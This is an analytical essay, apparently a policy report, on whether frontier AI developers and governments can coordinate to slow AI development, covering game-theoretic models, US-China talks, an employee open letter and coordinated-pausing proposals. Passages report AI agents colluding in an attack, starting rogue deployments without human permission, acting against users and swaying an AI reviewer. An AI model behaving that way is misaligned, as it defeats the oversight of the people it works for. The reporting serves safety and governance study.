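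A slowdown therefore threatens future growth and share prices more than present output. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump has said he is open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Losses on that scale are possible, since Anthropic alone is worth more than $1 trillion. A fall in share prices does not reduce output by the same amount, but it makes people spend less, and a crash could take away more than the boom added. Bostrom lists a recession among the ways a pause could do harm, because people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is.

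Investment would fall less if developers could keep selling their existing models, since data centres would still have customers. Investment might also move abroad. Trump announced in November that the government would penalise companies that try to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the penalties work, they would also make it harder for companies to avoid a domestic limit by moving abroad.

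### The American lead over China

The US government highly values its lead in AI. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters, using his abbreviation for "super intelligence", by which he means AI in general. According to Frudd, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American developers to stay at the frontier.

Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the lead at 4 to 8 months. Amodei's figure is an upper limit and the other is a typical range, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

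If American developers stopped, China would probably need longer than that to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American ones. They use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a method called distillation. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have no better models to learn from and fewer new ideas to copy or steal.

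The estimate implies that this help is very large. Suppose China stays six months behind the United States, which means it is progressing at the same speed. If the Americans stop, China needs six months of progress at that speed to catch up. If catching up takes a year, China must be moving at half its former speed. With a four-month lead, it would be moving at one-third of its former speed, and with an eight-month lead, at two-thirds. American models and ideas would then account for the rest, which is between one-third and two-thirds of China's present pace.

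The evidence does not settle whether distillation helps that much. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. The accusation supports the claim that distillation is common, but not any particular figure for its contribution. In the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

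Chinese companies can keep distilling the models that American companies already sell, so they would lose little help in the first weeks of an American pause. They would lose more as they approached the frontier and ran out of stronger models to learn from. A six-week delay at Anthropic probably slows China very little, especially as Chinese companies can use OpenAI's or Google's models instead. A long slowdown across the whole American industry would have more effect. The effect would also be greater if developers withheld their strongest models from customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because outsiders need access to a model to distil it.

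Theft could make racing self-defeating. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to protect their secrets against a foreign state. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might soon steal it and erase their lead. A country that slowed down while quickly improving its security could end up with a larger lead when it matters most. This depends on companies using the time to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing in its current delay.

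A shortage of chips also holds China back. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chips, and that China's chip industry was probably many years behind. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls give the United States more time to slow down safely, however much distillation helps China.

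### One year alone, or many years together

A country that slows down alone must speed up again or give up its lead once a rival gets close. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing its own developers can give the United States about a year more at most, unless China chooses to regulate its developers too. It thinks an international agreement could add years, and potentially decades. If every country able to train frontier models joined and kept to the limit, nobody would be catching up, and the slowdown could last as long as the parties wanted.

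Even a one-year delay could be worthwhile. To illustrate its proposal, the AI Futures Project imagines that AI has just fully automated programming and, at full speed, would surpass top human experts at almost everything in 18 months. It supposes that continuing at full speed would carry a 75% risk of AI irreversibly taking control, and that careful pacing could reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If a takeover meant death, an average person's chance of survival would rise from 25% to 58%, even after subtracting a year of deaths at Bostrom's high rate. The group is very uncertain about these figures, but a much smaller reduction in risk would still justify the delay.

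A joint slowdown takes longer to arrange than a domestic one. Washington can act alone at home, though some measures may need Congress, while an international agreement needs at least two governments to accept the same limits and inspectors. The United States and China would also have to worry about secret data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic rules, because the experience would help in designing an international system and China might follow the example.

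The two-player game from the first section shows how these costs interact. The players are the United States and China, and the starting point is the stag hunt. In every case below, racing alone is worth 6 and racing together is worth 4. The first change assumes that a country that slows alone can speed up again before its rival overtakes it, which raises the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 3. The second assumes that a joint slowdown delays medical and economic benefits, which lowers each side's payoff from slowing together by 1 or more points. The table shows how each change affects the confidence threshold.

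| Case | Both slow | Slows alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stag hunt | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| The country can speed up again in time | 8 | 3 | 33% |
| Delayed benefits cost 1 point | 7 | 0 | 80% |
| Both changes | 7 | 3 | 50% |
| Delayed benefits cost 3 points | 5 | 3 | no level is enough |

A secure lead makes it easier for a country to slow down first, because it can reverse course if its rival does not follow. Large benefits from AI make it harder. If a country loses more than 2 points by delaying those benefits, racing alone is better for it than slowing together, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is more than 4 points, both countries would rather race than slow down together. Trump's public view, that AI is almost entirely good and that the winner of the race takes everything, fits a high payoff for racing better than a stag hunt.

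### When a pause ends

Computing power and better algorithms can accumulate during a pause. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once, and AI may improve much faster than it would have without a pause. McAleese lists this surplus, which researchers call a hardware overhang, among the factors that could make AI more dangerous.

Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. After a two-year pause, developers could train a model with nine times as much computing power as before, without first training one with three times as much. If better algorithms also doubled what developers could do with each chip every year, the combined increase would be 36-fold. Both growth rates are illustrative. Bostrom adds that the world would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In an extreme case, a pause could last until anyone could run a dangerous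 model on consumer hardware, and governments could no longer control it.

Using the chips to serve customers during the pause avoids waste but does not remove the danger, because developers can switch them back to training. Governments could prevent a surplus by limiting chip production, but that would hurt investors much more. A pause that costs the economy little may therefore be riskier when it ends.

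The surplus of chips matters less when one country slows down alone, because that slowdown is likely to be short. The surplus can help the country that slowed, since spare chips let it speed up quickly if its rival gets too close. In a long joint slowdown, the same chips increase the reward for breaking the agreement first. The AI Futures Project compares them to dry tinder, and its *AI 2040* scenario proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response.

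This is a serious objection to a complete stop that ends suddenly, but a weaker one to pacing. If developers keep training gradually more capable models, less of the improvement is left for when the slowdown ends, and researchers have new models to study at each stage.

### Washington and Beijing since September

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI risks while Trump was publicly rejecting a slowdown. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they held their first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

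At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a hotline for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's official news agency, Xinhua, announced the same two measures in *Urgent* (2026) but kept the term "artificial intelligence".

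The hotline may help the two governments contain a serious accident, but the White House gave no starting date for it. The White House also did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat broader plan. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

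Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

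On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, a marked change after he had long argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. He had also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

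So far the governments have agreed on measures that don't weaken either one's position in the race. Bessent made this distinction when he said that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". A limit on the pace of development would greatly affect competition, and neither government has publicly offered one.

Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Export controls may conflict with coordination. They protect the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they may also make it harder to convince Beijing that a joint slowdown isn't meant to keep China behind. The *Global Times*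 had already interpreted his September proposal as an attempt to do that.

### Technologies that states gave up

States have often delayed or abandoned technologies that looked strategically valuable. They considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States never built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also gave up plans for nuclear-powered aircraft and several space-based missile defences. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years.

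Some of this restraint followed agreements, such as the treaties that ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. That supports Grace's view that restraint does not always need a treaty.

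There have probably been more cases of restraint than we know of, since a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces and people remember the failures of arms control better than its successes. Historians can also mistake a decision to hold back for proof that the technology would never have worked. But in the known cases, only some governments held back because they feared the risks or wanted to honour treaties. Others ran out of money, doubted that the technology would work or lost interest because of political infighting. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. That delayed one line of AI research, but it is not evidence that a government will give up AI because it is dangerous.

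AI also lacks features that made earlier restraint easier. Many of the abandoned projects needed years of work before they could produce anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. But several companies in at least two countries are developing frontier AI, and they earn money from each new model while they develop the next. Public opposition helped to stop some earlier technologies, and it may be growing against AI too. In November's midterm elections, voters from both US parties showed that they opposed unrestricted building of data centres, according to KJZZ.

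## Does it help when everyone knows that everyone sees the risk?

A developer that sees the danger of racing may race anyway because it doubts that its rivals see the danger too. Common knowledge of the danger removes that doubt. This can be enough to make a slowdown possible in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to slow down if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each prefers to race whatever the others do, common knowledge helps only if what developers learn also makes racing less attractive to them.

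### How private warnings fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes common knowledge from mutual knowledge, which everyone has without necessarily knowing that anyone else does. In its example, every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but each thinks nobody else knows. This becomes common knowledge when one student says aloud that the teacher will be late. The students learn nothing new about the teacher, but each now knows that everyone knows, that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

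People can exchange many private messages without reaching common knowledge. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* with two players, only one of whom learns which of two games they are playing. With the two developers' payoffs, his game works as follows.

The danger from AI is equally likely to be small, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, or large, which makes it a stag hunt. Only developer A learns which, from its own tests. If the danger is large, A's computer automatically emails developer B. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

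Suppose B receives nothing. Either the danger is small and A sent no email (a 50% chance at the outset), or the danger is large and the first email got lost (a 5% chance). B therefore thinks it 91% likely that the danger is small, in which case A will race, so B races.

Now suppose A knows that the danger is large but gets no reply. Either its own email got lost (10%) or B's confirmation did (9%), so A thinks it 53% likely that B never heard the warning and will race. A can be at most 47% confident that B will slow down, but it needs to be 67% confident to slow down itself, so it races too.

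If B does receive the warning but hears nothing after confirming it, B faces the same problem. There is a 53% chance that A never got the confirmation, and in that case A races. The same reasoning applies at every later step. After 20 emails both developers know that the danger is large, and each knows that the other knows, but both still race and get 4 instead of 8. More reliable email would not help. Even if only 1% of emails got lost, the developer waiting for a reply would put the chance that its own last email had failed at slightly over 50%.

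A public warning avoids this problem. Suppose a government agency publishes A's test results, and each developer has a 90% chance of reading them. A developer that has read them is 90% confident that its rival has too. If it expects any developer that has read them to slow down, slowing is worth 7.2 and racing 5.8. The 10% failure rate that made the email exchange fail does no harm here, because neither developer is waiting for a confirmation. A single private email that B could not answer would work for the same reason, but executives who privately warn a rival usually expect an answer.

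Coordination doesn't require perfect common knowledge. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes a weaker condition called common p-belief, in which everyone thinks a claim is at least p likely to be true, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks this, and so on. Players who could coordinate with common knowledge can nearly always coordinate with common p-belief if p is close enough to 1.

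Private warnings also work better when developers lose less by slowing down. In the previous section, a country that could speed up again in time needed only 33% confidence that its rival would slow. A developer with that threshold could slow down even if its email went unanswered, since it could still be 47% confident that its rival would slow down too.

### Do people really reason like this?

Real people cooperate more readily than the players in Rubinstein's game. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites numerous experiments on similar problems in which many people cooperate after a few messages. He imagines a general who has exchanged several messages with an ally and concludes that any sensible person in the ally's position would now attack. The general realises that the ally cannot be sure the latest message arrived, but decides this does not matter and attacks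 too.

Lederman argues that the paradox of the electronic mail game depends on assuming that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Without that assumption, rational players can coordinate after finitely many messages. The game therefore exaggerates how fragile private coordination is. In experiments cited by *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, stag hunt players cooperated more often when they could first communicate in both directions.

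But a developer deciding whether to give up months of its lead has more reason to worry about a misunderstanding than a volunteer in an experiment does. It also has lawyers and strategists employed to consider what the rival might be thinking.

### What common knowledge changes in each game

In the stag hunt, common knowledge of the danger makes it reasonable for a developer to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will slow down, but it does not guarantee that confidence. Each developer can know that the danger is large, and know that the other knows, and still race because it expects the other to race.

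Developers must also agree on how much to slow down. Morris and Shin show that coordination is much harder when people can choose from a continuous range of actions and each wants to match the others. Even if everyone is almost certain which action is best, and almost certain that the others are too, they may be able to coordinate only on an action that stays the same whatever the circumstances. A simple limit announced in advance may therefore be easier to coordinate on than a pace that developers keep adjusting to the latest evidence.

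In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by not slowing, however confident it is that its rival will slow, but new evidence about the danger can change the payoffs. In the earlier case, where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% is in a prisoner's dilemma. If new evidence raises its estimate to 15%, it is in a stag hunt, and slowing becomes its better choice once it is 63% confident that its rival will slow too.

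The evidence would have that effect even if the developer received it privately. Publication matters because the developer also needs to know whether its rival's estimate has risen, since a rival that still puts the risk at 8% will race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risks already make racing against a country's own interests. If that is right, the main obstacle is that governments and companies don't yet believe it.

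Publicity can also make racing less attractive. A company that ignores a well-known danger will find it harder to plead ignorance to a court, its customers or its own staff after an accident. Like any other penalty, the expected blame ends the dilemma only if it is large enough.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They argued that society may need more time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated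 AI development".

Some of the most senior people in the industry signed the letter, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called the letter the most important open letter in years. According to a count he quotes, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google or DeepMind. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff, based on LinkedIn employee numbers.

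OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more cautious about timing, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason drawn from game theory. He also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

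Schulman's reasoning is sound but limited. The top scientists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed the same public statement, so each can see the others' names and knows that the others can see theirs. None of them now has to wonder whether the others privately dismiss the risk. But no signatory promised to slow down or said it was time to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the statement's success depended on this, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on when it should start or how great the danger is. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

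The wording that attracted so many signatures also limits what developers can infer from them. A developer can conclude that its rivals' leading scientists take the risk seriously, but learns much less about whether those rivals would give up revenue to reduce it.

Some important players were missing from the statement. Mowshowitz considered Musk's SpaceX the one conspicuous absence. His list of key signatories includes neither Sam Altman nor Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and none of the companies he mentions is Chinese. Most employees of the companies involved did not sign either, though many may not have been asked. Musk and Altman both supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which partly filled the gap among American companies. But American developers still learned nothing new from the statement about how their Chinese rivals see the risk.

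### Evidence that governments can make public

A statement of concern is more persuasive when rivals can examine the evidence behind it. Governments can require developers to report serious incidents and then publish the findings. They can also publish measurements of what frontier models can do, and order independent investigations when something goes wrong. In the United States, much of this depends on the companies' cooperation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, complained after the Hugging Face attack that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

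METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what shared evidence could look like. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to become substantially easier within months.

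The report is more useful for coordination than four separate company reports would be, because one organisation studied all four developers over the same month and each developer can see that the others took part. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company that has seen such behaviour in its own models can learn from the report that its rivals have the same problem.

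METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined a single case in more depth. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then twice asked them back and gave them more data after they raised questions and pointed out gaps.

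Both reports depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. They could not veto the report but could remove private information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and marginal to its conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact private information and set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

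The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to read them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

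METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved and study their training data. If a government made this compulsory, investigators would have less reason to soften their findings to keep a company's goodwill. Companies could also be more confident that a rival reporting no accidents had had none, since under voluntary reporting the rival may have kept them quiet.

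### Knowing the danger and knowing who is ahead

More information can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which teams become more dangerous as they learn more about one another's capabilities.

Each of n teams draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety does more to help a team win when μ is low.

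The table shows the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the formulas in the report.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by m and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − m, so winning is worth about s − m to that team, while losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore try to overtake unless the leader's safety is at most m / e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead takes a 50% risk of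 disaster. If the two teams know they are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

Ignorance is safest in every row, and in every row but the last, each further piece of information adds danger. In the last row, where teams are less hostile and differ little in capability, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own position. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk, and in most cases so does having fewer teams.

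The July 2026 experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A ranking of developers could therefore make those near the bottom less careful. But the participants were not running AI companies, and the race was highly simplified.

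An important limitation of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that its teams choose once and cannot agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines companies that can respond to each other over time, and reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. The longer a company's most advanced models stay inside the company before rivals can see what they do, the larger the lead it can build by secretly breaking an agreement, and the more tempting it is to do so. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

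Information about who is ahead can make an uncoordinated race more dangerous, but it can also help hold an agreement together. Information about the danger itself is more likely to help in both situations, because it reduces what a developer can expect to gain by racing. Before there is an agreement, governments should therefore prefer to publish incidents and test results that apply to the whole industry. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR similarly tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

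The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. If a government announces that at least one developer's AI can now do most AI research, every developer whose AI can't do this learns that it is behind. Keeping developers ignorant of their positions is also much less realistic than it was in 2013, since anyone can test a rival's released models. A government can still avoid adding to what rivals know about unreleased models.

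### Are the warnings credible?

Many of the loudest warnings come from companies that could profit from the response. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. He also doubts that METR is independent enough to check the company, in a field where evaluators and developers know one another well. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, reports that some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that future rules should not favour a few large companies over smaller competitors.

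A warning from a company with a motive to exaggerate may be true, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is large. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is large and 60% of the time when it is small, its warning should raise the rival's estimate only to 27%. A warning from an independent investigator who would warn just as often when the danger is large, but only 10% of the time when it is small, should raise the estimate from 20% to 69%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why governments should invest in evidence that does not come from the companies' own statements.

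Some of the existing evidence meets that standard better than Amodei's essays do. OpenAI had little commercial reason to invent an embarrassing security failure, and outside researchers examined the transcripts. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Karpf's own comparison with banking also supports stronger public oversight, because he argues that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

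Disagreement about the risk itself is harder to overcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Mowshowitz argues that governments can prepare for a slowdown without settling the disagreement, since they may need the option even if the danger is uncertain. That is a good reason to build the tools, but it is not enough to persuade a sceptical developer to use them. Public debate can also make the disagreement more visible. If everyone knows that one capable rival rejects the warnings, even developers that accept them have less reason to expect a joint slowdown.

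## Do mutual promises among developers hold?

Developers that agree about the danger can still lose by slowing down first, so each wants the others to promise to slow down too. The value of such a promise depends on when it takes effect and on what a developer loses by breaking it. So far, frontier developers have mostly made promises that require little sacrifice, and they have kept them unevenly.

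### Who goes first

A developer can pledge to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. In a stag hunt, a rival that believes the pledge will slow down too, because its payoff is 8 if it slows down and only 6 if it races. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival races and gets 10, while the developer that made the pledge gets 0.

The rival also has reason to doubt the pledge. Even in the stag hunt, a developer that plans to race gets 6 if its rival slows and 4 if its rival races, so it would make the same pledge as a developer that meant it.

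A conditional pledge ("we will if they do") protects the developer that makes it but may achieve nothing, because two developers can both keep such pledges and still race indefinitely, each waiting for the other to slow down first. Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026 came close to such a pledge.

An agreement can avoid this problem by taking effect only when enough developers have signed. Suppose two developers can sign an agreement to slow down that binds neither until both have signed. If both sign and keep to it, each gets 8. If only one signs, both go on racing and each gets 4, as if the agreement did not exist. Let q be the probability that the rival signs. Signing is then worth

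q × 8 + (1 − q) × 4

and refusing is worth 4. Signing is better if there is any chance at all that the rival will sign. Slowing down without an agreement requires 67% confidence in the stag hunt and is never the better choice in the dilemma.

The advantage grows with the number of developers. In the earlier example, a developer had four rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, and a single racer could spoil the slowdown. With the stag hunt's payoffs, slowing down is worth 5.2 and racing is worth 5.3, so the developer races. Signing an agreement that takes effect only if all five developers sign is worth 6.6.

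If an agreement takes effect only when every developer signs, any one of them can block it. If four out of five signatures are enough, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, because it can race alone while the others slow down. If two developers refuse to sign, the agreement never takes effect.

Developers are as tempted to race after an agreement takes effect as they were before. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival keeps its word gets 10 by racing and 8 by keeping its own. In the stag hunt, keeping its word is the better choice only while the developer is at least 67% confident that its rival is doing the same.

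Developers may resist the temptation to race if they expect to face each other again. Suppose two developers play the dilemma repeatedly and find out after each round who raced. Once either has raced, both race in every later round. A developer that cheats gains 2 points immediately but loses 4 in each later round, so it gains nothing overall if there is always at least a one-third chance of another round. If cheating takes two rounds to discover, that chance must be at least 58%. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the race soon may think another round is less likely than that, so promises could be weakest when the models are most dangerous.

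### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in September 2023 that developers should pause together whenever tests revealed a serious danger. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
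3. The other developers learn of the result and pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once a safety threshold is met, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The third step makes it easier for a developer to be honest about a dangerous model, because the developer does not fall behind by reporting it. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 reached only something like the second step. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and the two companies had no agreement requiring OpenAI to alert Anthropic or Anthropic to wait.

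Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
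| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Of the pausing schemes compared in "Coordinated Pausing", Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary one least, because public pressure may fade and a single developer that ignores it could cause severe harm. They think a mutual auditor, shared by several developers, best balances what is desirable with what developers might accept, though they want governments to eventually make pausing a legal requirement. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals (now METR) could act as the mutual auditor.

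Each of the stronger versions has problems. Courts often cannot force a company to keep a contractual promise, so a developer could break the promise and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue, but they doubt that developers would sign such a contract, and it might also break competition law. Developers may not trust a single auditor with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. Laws take time to pass, companies may lobby to weaken them, and a government friendly to the industry may not enforce them.

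Developers could also manipulate the scheme. A developer could trigger a pause to hold back the competitors behind it or to catch up with those ahead. It could also train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or release a different version from the one the auditor tested. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested was not the one OpenAI released. They suggest keeping some tests secret and checking that the released model gives the same kinds of answers as the tested one.

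The proposal does not define its most important term, how badly a model must do to fail. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but low enough to catch dangerous models. Without a specific threshold, a developer cannot estimate how often it would have to pause or how much signing would cost.

They acknowledge that the case for their scheme rests on plausibility rather than experience. Part of that case is also out of date. They were not very worried that China would catch up during a pause, partly because they thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. Those companies are now only months behind.

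### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

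The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most of the leading American developers, averaged 74%, so the companies that matter most for a slowdown scored higher than the rest.

Companies scored well on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a government body test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. That would be a serious weakness in a slowdown, because anyone who stole a paused developer's model could continue developing it.

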